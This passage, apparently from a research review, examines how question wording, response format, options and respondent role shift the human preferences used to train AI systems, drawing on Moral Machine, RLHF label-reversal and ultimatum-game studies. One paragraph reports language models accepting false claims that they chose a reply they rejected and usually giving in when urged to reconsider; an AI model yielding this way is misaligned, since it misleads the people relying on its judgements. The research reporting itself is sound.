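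The swap also came after the choice. In ordinary annotation, the software would already have saved the original answer, and the experiment doesn't show that this answer was wrong. To find out whether people had a preference, Wu would have had to show them the same pair again later, without a swap, and see whether they chose the same reply. He lists this as future work. The experiment does show that asking annotators to confirm or explain their recorded choices is a weak way to catch recording errors.

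Replacing people with AI judges would not clearly solve this. Wu also told fifteen language models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, that they had picked the reply they had rejected. Nine almost never accepted this, and the other six accepted it up to 33% of the time. When the models had given only a choice, with no reasoning to look back on, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When the experimenter correctly stated a model's choice but urged it to reconsider, the typical model gave in 91% of the time. Newer models may behave differently, but a developer would need to test them before relying on their judgements.

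### Training on reversed labels

In a separate experiment, Wu took about 160,000 comparisons from the same dataset and reversed a random share of the labels, marking the reply people had preferred as the rejected one. He then trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on the altered data and tested them on unaltered comparisons.

He measured each reward model's accuracy, which was how often it gave the higher score to the reply people had preferred, and its reward margin, which was the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected replies. The smaller model's margin fell by half when about 16% of labels were wrong, and the larger model's when about 33% were wrong. But with 30% of labels wrong, the smaller model's accuracy had fallen by only 4.5 percentage points.

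This contrast arises mostly because random errors shrink a majority without reversing it, as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. Suppose 90% of people prefer reply A and 20% of labels are wrong. A then wins 74% of the recorded comparisons (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). The gap between the Bradley–Terry scores falls from about 2.2 to about 1.0, but A still has the higher score.

Stable accuracy is therefore partly good news, because the model still ranks most replies correctly. But if the score gaps shrink and the developer does not adjust the RLHF penalty for moving away from the original model, training will change the chatbot less. A stable average can also hide rankings that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. With 10% of labels reversed, accuracy fell by 0.9 points, but the smaller model ranked the two replies differently in 11% of the test pairs.

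Wu also tested whether using the damaged reward models to select replies would give worse results. He generated 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, took the one each reward model scored highest, and rescored it with a model trained on the unaltered labels. The benefit of selection shrank as the share of reversed labels grew and disappeared at 50%, as one would expect, since labels reversed half the time contain no information. But the scores each damaged model gave to its selected replies rose as the number of replies to choose from increased, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen no problem. The test did not include full RLHF training, and no person judged the selected replies.

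It also mattered which labels were wrong. Reversing the 30% of labels where the replies were closest in score nearly destroyed the reward margin, while reversing the 30% where they were furthest apart left it mostly intact. Wu considers this worrying because people are least certain about close pairs, and the kidney studies support him on that. But his test reversed every label in the close group, whereas a person who can't decide between two replies would get about half wrong, much as if they had tossed a coin. The test therefore shows the harm that could result if something, such as a leading instruction, pushed people the wrong way on close choices. It is weaker evidence of the harm from ordinary indecision.

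The 91% also can't be treated as a share of wrong labels to connect the two halves of the paper, because the swaps never entered any training data and a computer produced the reversed labels. Wu notes that his participants agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56% of the time, and suggests that real data may be approaching the level at which the reward signal halves. But the 56% doesn't measure how often annotators contradict themselves, since two people can disagree about a reply while each holds a steady view of it.

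### Which instability reaches the system

Inconsistent answers tend to average out when they are equally common on both sides and independent from person to person, and when the system needs only the order of the options. The annotators' ratings of the two app requests came close to meeting these conditions. On the controversial kidney pairs, people departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time. If annotators made random mistakes at that rate, reward models would score the options closer together but rank them in mostly the same order.

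More respondents would then help. On the kidney pair that split 53 to 47, for example, 52 people would be too few to identify the majority even if each of them gave the same answer every time. Averaging over many people helps less when a system learns from one person, such as a decision aid tuned to a single doctor. It also doesn't correct the size of the weights, which matters for a system that uses it, because random mistakes make every preference look weaker than it is.

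Other kinds of instability can remain no matter how many answers are averaged. A wording that makes most people see a request as more dangerous shifts the average. If priorities change over time, a system trained on old answers will keep following the old priorities. Filtering out respondents can also add bias if those removed share an opinion.

None of these studies traces the effect from the question to the behaviour of a finished system. *Moral Change or Noise?* comes closest. It repeated questions and trained models on the answers, but it did not vary the framing and tested the models only on predicting the same people's choices. Ghafouri and colleagues studied real annotators but did not train a model, and Wu trained reward models on artificial errors.

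A study of the whole chain from question wording to chatbot behaviour would randomly assign annotators to one of two equivalent wordings and ask them the same questions twice, some days apart. Some would see the same wording both times, to measure how much answers change even when the wording doesn't, and others would see the other wording the second time. The researchers would then train a reward model and a chatbot on each set of answers, repeating the training several times because two runs on the same data can also differ. New participants who did not know which chatbot was which would then compare the chatbots' behaviour on new requests.

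If chatbots trained under different wordings differed more than chatbots trained on two rounds of answers to the same wording, the framing would have affected the trained system. Otherwise, the framing effect would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation. The hospital could run a smaller version by building two sets of triage rules, one from each wording, applying both to last year's patients, and counting how many changed places in the queue. It would then do the same with two sets of rules built from repeated answers to a single wording.

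## Whether the response format and the options change the answer

Some people change their answer when asked the same question twice, but many more do when the question includes a new option or asks for a different kind of answer. Researchers have argued about this most openly over self-driving cars, where one set of answers seemed to support sparing children before the elderly and another seemed to support forbidding it.

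### The Moral Machine's forced choice

The Moral Machine is the online study whose data Noothigattu and colleagues averaged into a voting rule. Visitors see a car with failed brakes that will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves, and they click on the outcome they prefer. In one example from *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the man, woman and boy riding in the car.

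The crashes differ in nine factors. Six concern the victims: whether they are human or animal, young or old, male or female, fit or unfit, of high or low social status, and crossing legally or illegally. The others are the number of victims, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car has to swerve to save them. Each session has 13 crashes. According to Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, about 2.3 million volunteers took part. They made 39.61 million decisions.

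For each factor, Awad and colleagues calculated how much more often people spared one kind of character than the other, averaging over the other features of the crash. The difference for age was 0.49, which means that people spared the young about 75% of the time and the old about 25%, if young and old characters always faced each other. The strongest preferences were for humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. People also favoured women, fit characters and those of high status, but less strongly.

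The result for age conflicted with official guidance. In 2017, a German ethics commission proposed prohibiting self-driving cars from distinguishing between victims by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues did not think policymakers had to follow the public on this, but they warned that a government that gave children no special status would have to explain why and would face a backlash when a car sacrificed a child.

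The participants were volunteers, so the percentages may not represent any country's population. But the larger dispute was about the task, in which people could not say that a car should ignore age.

### Adding an option to treat people equally

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested what happens when people have the option of treating lives equally. They randomly divided 2,352 people, from roughly representative American and British samples, into two groups. One group had to choose, for example, between a car that kills elderly people to save children and one that does the reverse. The other group could also choose to "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally". Each of the eight questions covered a single factor, and none asked about pets.

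The answers of the group with two options closely matched the Moral Machine's results, so the simpler questions and the different sample probably don't explain the other group's answers. In that group, equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except the one about saving more people or fewer. About 80% chose it for age and 97.9% for gender, whereas 87.7% of the group with two options would save women.

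Because the groups differed only by chance, apparently at least 85.6% of people would give both answers about gender (87.7 + 97.9 − 100). The two answers don't necessarily contradict each other. A nurse who must send one of two equally ill patients in first might pick the younger one and still not want the hospital's software to use anyone's age.

In another of Bigman and Gray's studies, 993 people chose which of two cars to allow on the road. The first car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk. The second car's decisions also depended on personal features such as age, gender and status. About 90% chose the first car, so the support for equality did not depend on having a third option. But the question bundled the personal features together, so someone who wanted cars to spare children had to choose one that also favoured people of high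 status.

### The reply and the sliders

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected to the wording of the new option. Both original options mention killing, but "treat equally" does not, although somebody still dies. They pointed out that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe the same policy and sound much worse. They did not report testing that version.

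Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection. In a further study, their third option said that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Awad and colleagues compared the two studies and found that the new wording had reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Some of that drop may instead come from a difference in participants, since the later study recruited Americans from a different online panel. Even so, 92.6% wanted cars to ignore gender, 88.8% fitness and 84.7% status. The result changed for lawfulness, with 53.1% preferring to spare people who were obeying the law.

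Awad and colleagues also published new data from the Moral Machine website. After their 13 decisions, visitors could set a slider for each factor, such as one running from a baby to an elderly person. The midpoint meant equal treatment, and no label made it sound kind or cruel. More than 99% of the visitors who saw the sliders moved at least one, which gave the researchers answers from 585,531 people.

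| Factor | Choice between two crashes | Three options | Sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans or pets | Strongly favours humans | Not asked | Favours humans |
| More or fewer lives | Strongly favours more | Favours more | Favours more |
| Young or old | Strongly favours the young | About 80% for equality | Favours the young |
| Crossing legally or illegally | Favours the lawful | Depends on the wording | Favours the lawful |
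| High or low status | Favours high status | Equality | Equality |
| Fit or unfit | Weakly favours the fit | Equality | Equality |
| Women or men | Weakly favours women | Equality | Equality |

The slider results therefore support each side on different factors. They support Bigman and Gray on gender, fitness and status. Awad and colleagues acknowledged that, for status, what people chose in the crashes clearly differed from what they said they wanted. They suggested that the crash choices had revealed a bias against low-status victims that people would not want a car to act on. The main remaining disagreement is about age.

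But the sliders also framed the question, because each one started at an estimate of the visitor's preference, based on the crashes she had just judged. Visitors who had spared the young, for example, had to move the slider from the young side to reach equality. If they adjusted too little, as people do when they price bets, the slider answers would match the crash decisions more closely than they should. The researchers found the same pattern when they analysed only the sliders that people had moved, but a person who moves a slider can still stop short of where she would have placed it without a starting point.

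### What each method can show about age

The results for age can be reconciled. Suppose 80% of people want cars to ignore age and 20% want them to spare the young. If about 68% of the first group choose to spare the young when they have to pick, the young are spared about 74% of the time (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.68), which is close to the Moral Machine's figure.

Awad and colleagues argue that people who wanted age to be ignored could have ignored it themselves, because every crash also differed in some other way, such as whether the car had to swerve. If they had, the first group in this example would have split evenly between young and old, and the young would have been spared only 60% of the time. The actual figure is higher, which suggests that many people who reject age as a policy still use it when they have to decide who dies. This inference is tentative, because the two figures come from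 different samples and tasks.

A forced choice can show how much weight people give one factor relative to another. For example, it can help estimate how many elderly people would have to be at risk before the public would let a child die to save them. But it can't distinguish someone who thinks self-driving cars should favour children from someone who thinks the cars should ignore age and saves the child only because she has to choose somebody.

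A question with an equality option can identify someone who wants people treated equally, but it doesn't show what she would give up for equality, because it asks about one factor at a time. "Treat equally" is an incomplete instruction, since a self-driving car that can't avoid a crash will still hit someone. An engineer would have to add another rule, such as staying on course or choosing at random, and people may not like that rule when they see it applied.

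Awad and colleagues leave open whether the two methods measure the same stable preferences in different ways or bring out different parts of preferences that people have not yet settled, and their data fit both explanations. Either way, if the hospital wants to know whether its software may use age to order the queue, it should ask that directly before asking people to choose between a younger patient and an older one. Freedman and colleagues did this in their kidney study, first asking which patient characteristics ought to count.

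### Two options or four

A forced choice rules out other answers besides refusing to use a factor. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, studied what happens when people can also choose a compromise or a different approach. They collected 307 dilemmas, about half adapted from film plots and half about decisions that an AI system might face. Each dilemma came with two conflicting options, and they added two more.

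In the hospital's case, the original options might be to read all outside records or none. A compromise would be to read them only when a patient's symptoms suggest an emergency. A reframed option, as Choi and colleagues call it, changes the terms of the conflict, for instance by giving every patient a short medical summary to carry and show when she chooses.

Five people judged each dilemma with four options, and a separate group judged the dilemmas with only the original two. With four options, one of the two added options won in 188 of the 307 dilemmas (61%). The compromise won in 36% and the reframed option in 25%.

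If people had picked at random, each of the four options would have won about a quarter of the time, and the two added options together about half. The reframed options therefore did no better than chance, and only the compromises were clearly popular. The evidence is also thin, because only 31 people took part across both versions and most were women under 30. With five votes spread over four options, two or three people could decide a dilemma.

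Larger studies suggest that compromise does appeal to people. Choi and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Guzmán and colleagues on dilemmas about war, in which 71% of 1,745 participants made a compromise judgement at least once. They also cite Ezio Di Nucci's work on the trolley problem, in which people became much less willing to intervene in the standard version when he introduced the possibility of sacrificing oneself. This result is more troubling for anyone who relies on a forced choice, because the extra option affected how people judged the original ones.

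The added options also changed which values people seemed to hold. Choi and colleagues had a language model label the values behind each option, then compared the labels of the options people chose in the two versions. With four options, justice's share of the labels was nearly 4 percentage points lower in both kinds of dilemma. Wisdom's share was about 6 points higher in the dilemmas from films, and freedom's was 4.5 points higher in those about AI systems. A compromise is more likely to be labelled "wisdom" than either of the positions it combines, so the list of options can change the apparent values even if the participants' own values stay the same.

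Who writes the options may matter too, especially if a developer asks language models to choose in place of people. Human participants favoured the added options at about the same rate whether people or GPT-5 had written them (60% and 62%). The 15 language models that Choi and colleagues tested favoured them at an average rate of 41% when people had written them and 82% when GPT-5 had. The two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas, so authorship may not explain the whole gap. But a developer who used one model to write the options and others to judge them could mistake a shared style for moral agreement.

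### Rating replies or comparing them

The format of a task can also affect the data that developers use to train chatbots. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected two kinds of judgement about replies from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. In one task, annotators rated each reply separately from 1 to 7. In the other, they compared two replies and chose the better one or called them equal. The researchers then checked whether the higher-rated reply also won the comparison.

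The two formats gave different results for 59.4% of the 500 pairs that people judged and 58% of the about 42,000 pairs that GPT-3.5 judged. Most of the differences between formats in the human judgements involved ties.

| Result for the same pair of replies | Share of the 500 pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats agree, including on ties | 40.6% |
| One format gives a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% |
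| The formats give opposite winners | 14.2% |

Ties are partly a result of the scale. If an annotator slightly prefers one of two good replies, she may give both a 6 and still pick a winner when she sees them together. Opposite winners are harder to explain this way. They made up about a third of the pairs where both formats produced a winner (14.2 out of 41.5).

Some of the disagreement would have occurred without any change of format. Bansal and colleagues found that one annotator's comparisons matched the combined verdict of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, the two formats agreed about 63% of the time (40.6 plus half of 45.0). So the ratings and the comparisons differed roughly as much as different people did within a single format, though the two figures may combine different numbers of people's answers. The headline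 figure of about 60% disagreement should therefore not be read as the effect of format alone. A cleaner test would have the same people repeat each task as well as switch between them.

Bansal and colleagues found that the replies in inconsistent pairs tended to be similar in quality. They also asked some annotators for their reasons. In one case, annotators who compared two replies preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated them marked the denser reply down, partly for not following the instructions. This suggests that the format can change which qualities people notice, at least when neither reply is clearly better.

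The researchers next tested whether the format affected a trained system. They had too few human judgements for this, so they trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. Alpaca generated 64 replies to each of 553 new requests, and each reward model picked the reply it scored highest. People then judged the selected replies against those of an older OpenAI model.

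When people compared replies, a randomly selected Alpaca reply won 33.9% of the time. Selecting the reply with a reward model trained on ratings raised this to 39.2%, and using one trained on comparisons raised it to 45.1%. When people instead rated replies one at a time, the gains were nearly equal, at 5 points for the model trained on ratings and 4.3 for the model trained on comparisons.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that each test favours the model trained in the same format, but their results support this only for the comparison test. The model trained on comparisons had a clear lead when people made comparisons, and the lead vanished when they gave ratings. The 0.7-point difference between the models in the rating test, over 553 requests, is well within chance, so it doesn't show that this test favoured the model trained on ratings. The pattern was similar when GPT-3.5 acted as the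 judge and when the researchers used the selected replies for further training.

These models were weak by current standards, and the exact percentages may not apply to newer ones. The experiment still shows that a company that both trains and evaluates a chatbot using comparisons could see steady improvement that a different test would not confirm.

### Applying somebody else's values

In most studies of response format, nobody knows which answer is right. Huber, Ariely and Fischer (2002) avoided this problem in *Expressing Preferences in a Principal-Agent Task* by giving people the values they had to express. Eighty business students acted as agents for a company that sold ski holidays. Bars on the screen showed how much the company cared about five features, such as price, the quality of the slopes and the chance of good snow. The students practised using the bars and earned more if their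 judgements matched the company's values.

Each student chose the best of three holidays and rated single holidays from 1 to 9. In a third task, called matching, they filled in a missing figure, such as a price or a score for the slopes, to make two holidays equally good. The researchers then worked out what values the students' answers implied and compared them with the company's.

| | Choice | Rating | Matching |
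|---|---|---|---|
| Extra weight on avoiding a feature's worst level | 39% | 18% | 6% |
| Extra weight on the feature used for matching | −7% | −9% | 46% |
| Seconds per judgement | 19 | 11 | 26 |
| Students' confidence, out of 100 | 63 | 57 | 43 |

The company valued two steps equally: from a feature's worst level to its middle level, and from the middle to the best. When students made choices, they acted as if the first step accounted for about 70% of the feature's value. They may have rejected any holiday with a very bad feature before considering what was good about it. Ratings showed a milder version of this bias. Matching almost avoided it but greatly exaggerated the weight of the feature that students had to fill in. This was the company's most important feature and should have had a weight of 36%, but the students' answers implied about 53%.

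A second study, with 60 students and more complicated values, produced the same kinds of bias. When choosing, students gave 30% too much weight to avoiding the worst level, and when matching, they gave 23% too much to the matching feature. Simulated careless answers did not reproduce this pattern, so random carelessness does not account for it.

The bars stayed on the screen, so the students did not have to work out what they wanted, and the distortions came from putting known values into a particular form. This supports the view that a format can add its own error to a stable value, although it can't show that people usually have stable values. Students felt most confident about their choices, but the choices had the largest bias against bad features, which is a reason not to treat choice as the most accurate format just because people find it natural.

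Annotators who apply a company's policy are in much the same position as these students. If the hospital told its nurses exactly how much it values privacy, accuracy and autonomy, then asked them to choose between versions of the assistant, they might reject the version with the least privacy more often than the policy justifies. Training the assistant on those choices would then make it more cautious than the hospital's policy.

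Huber and colleagues recommend adjusting the training or the task to the bias. They also note that matching can reliably compare things that people match against the same measure. If patients say how many extra minutes they would wait for more privacy and for more autonomy, both numbers may be too low, but their ratio should be more accurate.

### How the surrounding items change a score

Scores can shift even when the format and the item stay the same. In *Visual analogue scales, standard gambles, and relative risk aversion*, Robinson, Loomes and Jones-Lee asked people to rank descriptions of road injuries by how bad they were, then score each from 0 (death) to 100 (normal health). There were two sets of nine descriptions, and both included death, normal health and the same three injuries. In one set, most of the other injuries were minor and had no lasting effects, while in the other most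 left the person permanently disfigured or disabled.

People ranked the three shared injuries in the same order in both sets, but scored them significantly lower when the other injuries were minor. A broken leg looks worse among bruises and sprains than among permanent disabilities.

One explanation is that people try to use the whole scale and spread their answers along it. If someone spaces nine items evenly from 0 to 100, neighbouring items are 12.5 points apart. An injury that rises two places because worse injuries were added to the list gains 25 points, even though the person's opinion of it has not changed. Fixing the ends of the scale does not prevent this, since both sets had death and normal health as end points.

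Such shifts matter to health economists, who use these scores as weights when deciding which treatments are worth their cost. Other methods do not obviously solve the problem. Dolan and Sutton, in *Mapping visual analogue scale health state valuations onto standard gamble*, compared a scoring scale with two alternatives. In one, people state what risk of death they would accept for a chance of full health, and in the other, how many years of life they would give up for full health. They observe that different methods appear to produce different values for the same description of health.

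The hospital would have the same difficulty with a list of values. Privacy might score 80 when rated alongside screen colour and the assistant's tone of voice, but 55 alongside survival and freedom from pain. If the engineers used the score as a weight, the assistant's behaviour would depend on which other items were on the questionnaire.

### Conclusions that carry over to another format

Broad orderings have been the most stable across response formats and sets of options. The injuries kept their order when the list changed, and people wanted to save more lives whether they judged crashes, answered with three options or moved sliders. In earlier work, Alwin and Krosnick found similar overall orders from ratings and rankings of values, and the 37 public issues that Kahneman and colleagues studied ranked similarly on four measures. All of this evidence concerns group averages and items that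 mostly differ by a wide margin.

Results are much less dependable when the options are close. Ratings and comparisons of chatbot replies disagreed mostly when the replies were of similar quality. If a hospital finds privacy just ahead of accuracy in one format, accuracy could come first in another.

Vetoes can also be robust, but only if the format lets people express them. Large majorities said that cars should ignore gender, fitness and status under both of Bigman and Gray's wordings, and equality was the most common slider setting for all three. The 40 million forced-choice crash decisions did not reveal these vetoes and even suggested the opposite, and collecting more of them would not have helped.

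The results for age show that a strong preference in one format is not enough to establish a rule. Sparing the young was among the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine, yet about four in five people chose to treat young and old equally when they had that option. The Moral Machine result therefore supports only the conditional conclusion that, if a car must choose by age, most people want it to spare the young. Whether it should choose by age at all is a separate question, and people's answers depend on how researchers ask it.

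Numerical weights are the hardest to defend. The ski study shows they can be badly wrong even when people know the true values, and the injury study shows they can change even when the ranking stays the same. A clear ranking may be enough if the hospital only needs to know which of two conflicting values comes first. But an assistant that must calculate how many missed emergencies would justify opening a psychiatric record needs a number, and the hospital should not trust one that comes from a single response format.

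## Whether wording, role and stated purpose change the answer

A hospital can keep the same options and response format and still get different answers if it changes a label, asks people to answer as somebody else, or tells them how it will use their answers. A new label usually doesn't change the decision people are asked to make. But a nurse who learns that her answer will become a rule for every patient is making a different decision from a nurse judging a single case, so a different answer may be right.

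### Calling the same choice generous or fair

Tappin and Capraro (2018), in *Doing good vs. avoiding bad in prosocial choice*, asked people in the United States to choose between two ways of dividing money. The chooser received 13 cents either way, and two strangers received either 13 cents each or 23 and 13. The first split is equal, but economists would call the second more efficient because it pays out 49 cents in total instead of 39.

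The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions. Each version gave one split a moral label and called the other "Option 2".

| Label | Split that carried the label | Split the label favoured |
|---|---|---|
| "Be generous" | Efficient | Efficient |
| "Be ungenerous" | Equal | Efficient |
| "Be fair" | Equal | Equal |
| "Be unfair" | Efficient | Equal |

The analysis included 784 people. Among those who saw a label about generosity, 69% chose the efficient split, compared with 40% of those who saw a label about fairness. At least 29% of people would therefore have chosen differently under the other kind of label. Whether the label praised one split or criticised the other made no detectable difference.

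An earlier experiment by Capraro and Rand found a similar effect, but it paid the chooser 2 cents more for the efficient split, and the morally labelled choice always meant changing the starting amounts. Selfishness or a reluctance to act could therefore have influenced the results. Tappin and Capraro removed both problems, which makes the wording a more convincing explanation.

This is emphasis framing, because generosity and fairness both apply to the choice and each label mentions only one of them. A person who can see the case for either split, and has nothing to lose, may reasonably choose based on the label. The 69% does not prove that most people care more about the total than about equality.

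Tappin and Capraro think people are generous to strangers because they want to do what is morally right, not because they have a fixed preference for equality or efficiency. If so, people can infer from a label which option is the right one, and their answers will partly repeat the opinion of whoever wrote the label. A hospital that asked patients to choose between "protect my privacy" and "Option 2" would learn little about how much they value privacy.

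### How much positive and negative wording matters

McDonald and colleagues excluded economic games like this one from their meta-analysis, which covered 109 articles and 49,564 participants. The articles dealt with moral judgements about options described by either their good or their bad outcomes. When separate groups saw the two wordings, their answers differed by 0.50 standard deviations on average. The researchers then corrected for unpublished results by adding 93 hypothetical ones, which reduced the average to 0.22.

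Suppose 70% of patients in a survey would share their records under a positive wording. Under a negative wording, about half would share them if the effect were 0.50, and a little over 60% if it were 0.22. On the corrected estimate, a typical change of wording would leave a 70% majority above half but bring a 55% majority below it.

The effect of wording varies widely between surveys, however. About 80% of the variation between the published results reflected real differences between experiments, not chance. Before the correction, the estimated variation implies that most true effects lay between −0.1 and 1.1. Wording might make no difference to one question and have twice the average effect on another, so a designer has to test the question she intends to use.

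The evidence also comes mostly from one scenario, with 207 of the 243 separate effects involving Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem or a modified version of it. The original problem had an average effect of 0.55, compared with 0.46 for all other scenarios, including the modified versions. Since the modified versions averaged 0.53, the remaining 36 effects were probably a good deal smaller. A question about medical records is more like the scenarios behind those 36 effects than like an epidemic, so the overall average may overstate the framing effect for the hospital.

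Recruiting different people would not obviously reduce the framing effect. McDonald and colleagues found no significant difference in its size between students and other participants, or between online and laboratory studies. The effect was also not significantly smaller when no lives were at stake.

### The car people approve of and the car they would buy

For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys in the United States about how self-driving cars should behave in unavoidable crashes. In the first, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved, and in the second survey only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one.

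People answered differently when asked what they would buy. In the third survey, some participants imagined riding with a family member. On average, they still rated the sacrifice as moral, but they were reluctant to buy a car that would make it. On a 100-point scale, their median likelihood of buying was 19 for a car that would sacrifice them and 50 for one that would protect them.

Another 267 people divided 100 points among several ways to program a car, once by how moral each program was, once by how comfortable they would be with other people's cars having it, and once by how likely they would be to buy a car with it. A program that killed the car's own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for other people's cars, but only 33 for a car they would buy themselves.

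These answers are consistent. A person can believe that everyone would be safer if all cars minimised deaths and still want her own car to be an exception. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because each person has a reason to avoid the arrangement that would be best for all.

Average support for legally requiring such sacrifices was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario, even though a law that applied to every car would remove the exception. The median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without regulation and 21 with it. Participants may have objected to the government deciding who dies, or they may still have been thinking as passengers.

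The two kinds of answer help with different decisions. A regulator needs to know what customers would buy if it wants to predict whether a rule will discourage people from choosing safer cars, and so lead to more deaths. Bonnefon and colleagues caution that even these figures reflect the very beginning of public debate and could change. Purchase intentions are a poor guide to which rule is fair, because pedestrians can also die in these crashes and have no say in which cars other people buy.

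### The same crash from three positions

Bonnefon and colleagues asked different questions about morality, purchases and laws. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) changed only the participant's role. They randomly assigned 1,390 participants across four experiments in Germany to answer as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Participants saw sketches of a self-driving car that had to hit either an obstacle, which would kill its passengers, or the pedestrians ahead. They had 15 seconds to say how the car should act.

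In every experiment, people who answered as pedestrians were the most willing to sacrifice the passengers, and those who answered as passengers were the least willing. But when one person's death would save several others, majorities in all three roles wanted to save the larger group, including people whose own character would die. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) also found that people's choices were affected by their perspective and by whether they decided intuitively or after deliberation.

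Some participants might have volunteered to die in order to look good. Mayer and colleagues tested this in a fifth experiment with a method that hides individual answers. Each person reads a sensitive statement together with an unrelated one, such as "I was born in November or December". She reports only whether both or neither are true of her, or exactly one. Let *p* be the known share of people for whom the unrelated statement is true, and *m* the share who answer "both or neither". The share for whom the sensitive statement is true is then

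(m + p − 1) / (2p − 1).

If a sixth of people were born in those two months and 40% answer "both or neither", the sensitive statement is true of 65% of respondents, but nobody can tell which ones. Using this method, the researchers found no evidence that people had exaggerated their willingness to sacrifice themselves.

Self-interest does not explain every effect of role. Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019), in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, showed 184 people crashes in virtual reality and ran a second study with simpler animations. People who saw the crash as pedestrians preferred to endanger the car's occupants rather than themselves. When the alternative was to endanger other pedestrians, they showed no such tendency to protect themselves.

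Someone in the pedestrian's role may notice that the people in the car created the danger, a fact that a passenger might overlook. The German ethics commission treated this as a good reason when it said that those who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who had no part in it. But the public does not seem to accept this rule without exceptions, since most of Mayer and colleagues' participants would sacrifice one pedestrian to save several passengers.

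Whether changing a respondent's role introduces an error depends on how her answer is used. The same people die in the scenario whichever role she is given, so her role should not affect an impartial judgement. Her answer is still good evidence of how the rule looks to people in that position. A hospital that asked its nurses to answer as patients would learn something about patients' concerns, but it could not treat the result as an impartial judgement of the policy.

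### Choosing a rule before knowing one's position

People can also choose a rule before they know whom it will help. The philosopher John Rawls proposed this "veil of ignorance" as a way to choose fair principles for a society. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tried it in five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees in a computer game, where some positions had many more trees than others. The participant chose whether an AI assistant should help the worst-off players or collect as many trees as possible by helping those already doing well.

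In the first four studies, people who did not know their position chose to help the worst-off more often than people who knew it. In most of the studies, they were also more likely to mention fairness when explaining their choices. In the second study, the researchers later moved people to new positions, so that some who had chosen to help the worst-off would now gain by switching. Within this group, 66% of those who had first chosen without knowing their position kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known it.

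In the fifth study, the researchers tested the effect of wording by replacing their descriptions of the two rules, one of which mentioned the "most disadvantaged" players, with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B". With these labels, whether people knew their position had no statistically significant effect on which rule they chose. This might mean that the original wording had prompted people to think about fairness. But even with the neutral labels, people who did not know their position mentioned fairness more often than those who did.

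The fifth study, with 235 participants, may also have been too small to detect an effect. In the first study, which was about the same size, not knowing one's position multiplied the odds of choosing to help the worst-off by 9.3. In two studies of about 890 people each, it multiplied the odds by only 2.6 and 2.2, and a study of 235 people could easily miss an effect of that size. So the result is a reason to test the wording of principles for AI systems, but it doesn't show that the wording produced the earlier effects.

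### When people know that they are training an AI

People may also judge differently when writing a policy. Kallioinen and colleagues describe a study by Luzuriaga and colleagues in which some participants programmed a self-driving car and others drove in a simulator. Those who programmed the car were more willing than the drivers to endanger its occupants to save pedestrians.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, studied a similar change with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. People often reject small offers, even though someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero.

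In the first experiment, about 200 people responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10. Half of the offers supposedly came from an AI and half from other people. The researchers told one group that their answers would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and reminded them with a picture of a webcam in each round. The other group heard nothing about training.

People who thought they were training an AI more often rejected offers of $3 or less than people who did not. The test results imply that the groups' acceptance rates for these offers differed by about 0.4 standard deviations. In a second experiment with over 300 people, the difference was 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. The difference was about as large when participants knew that only other people would meet the AI, so they were not just trying to get better offers for themselves later.

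Participants gave up very little money by rejecting unfair offers. The researchers paid each participant 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents if that round was chosen, and less than a cent on average. Treiman and colleagues note that people accept more unfair offers when more money is at stake, so the effect might shrink with higher stakes. But stakes are also low for annotators and survey respondents, whose answers usually cost them nothing.

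The change could outlast the training. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, report five experiments in which people again rejected more unfair offers when they believed they were training an AI. The researchers later invited people back and told them their answers would no longer train anything, but those who had trained an AI before still rejected more unfair offers. The researchers interpret this as a habit, but the first session could also have made people care more about fairness.

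The researchers did not ask participants for their reasons. In a Washington University in St. Louis news release about the experiments, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool says participants may not have been thinking about the future at all. The mention of training may just have brought out a natural dislike of unfair offers.

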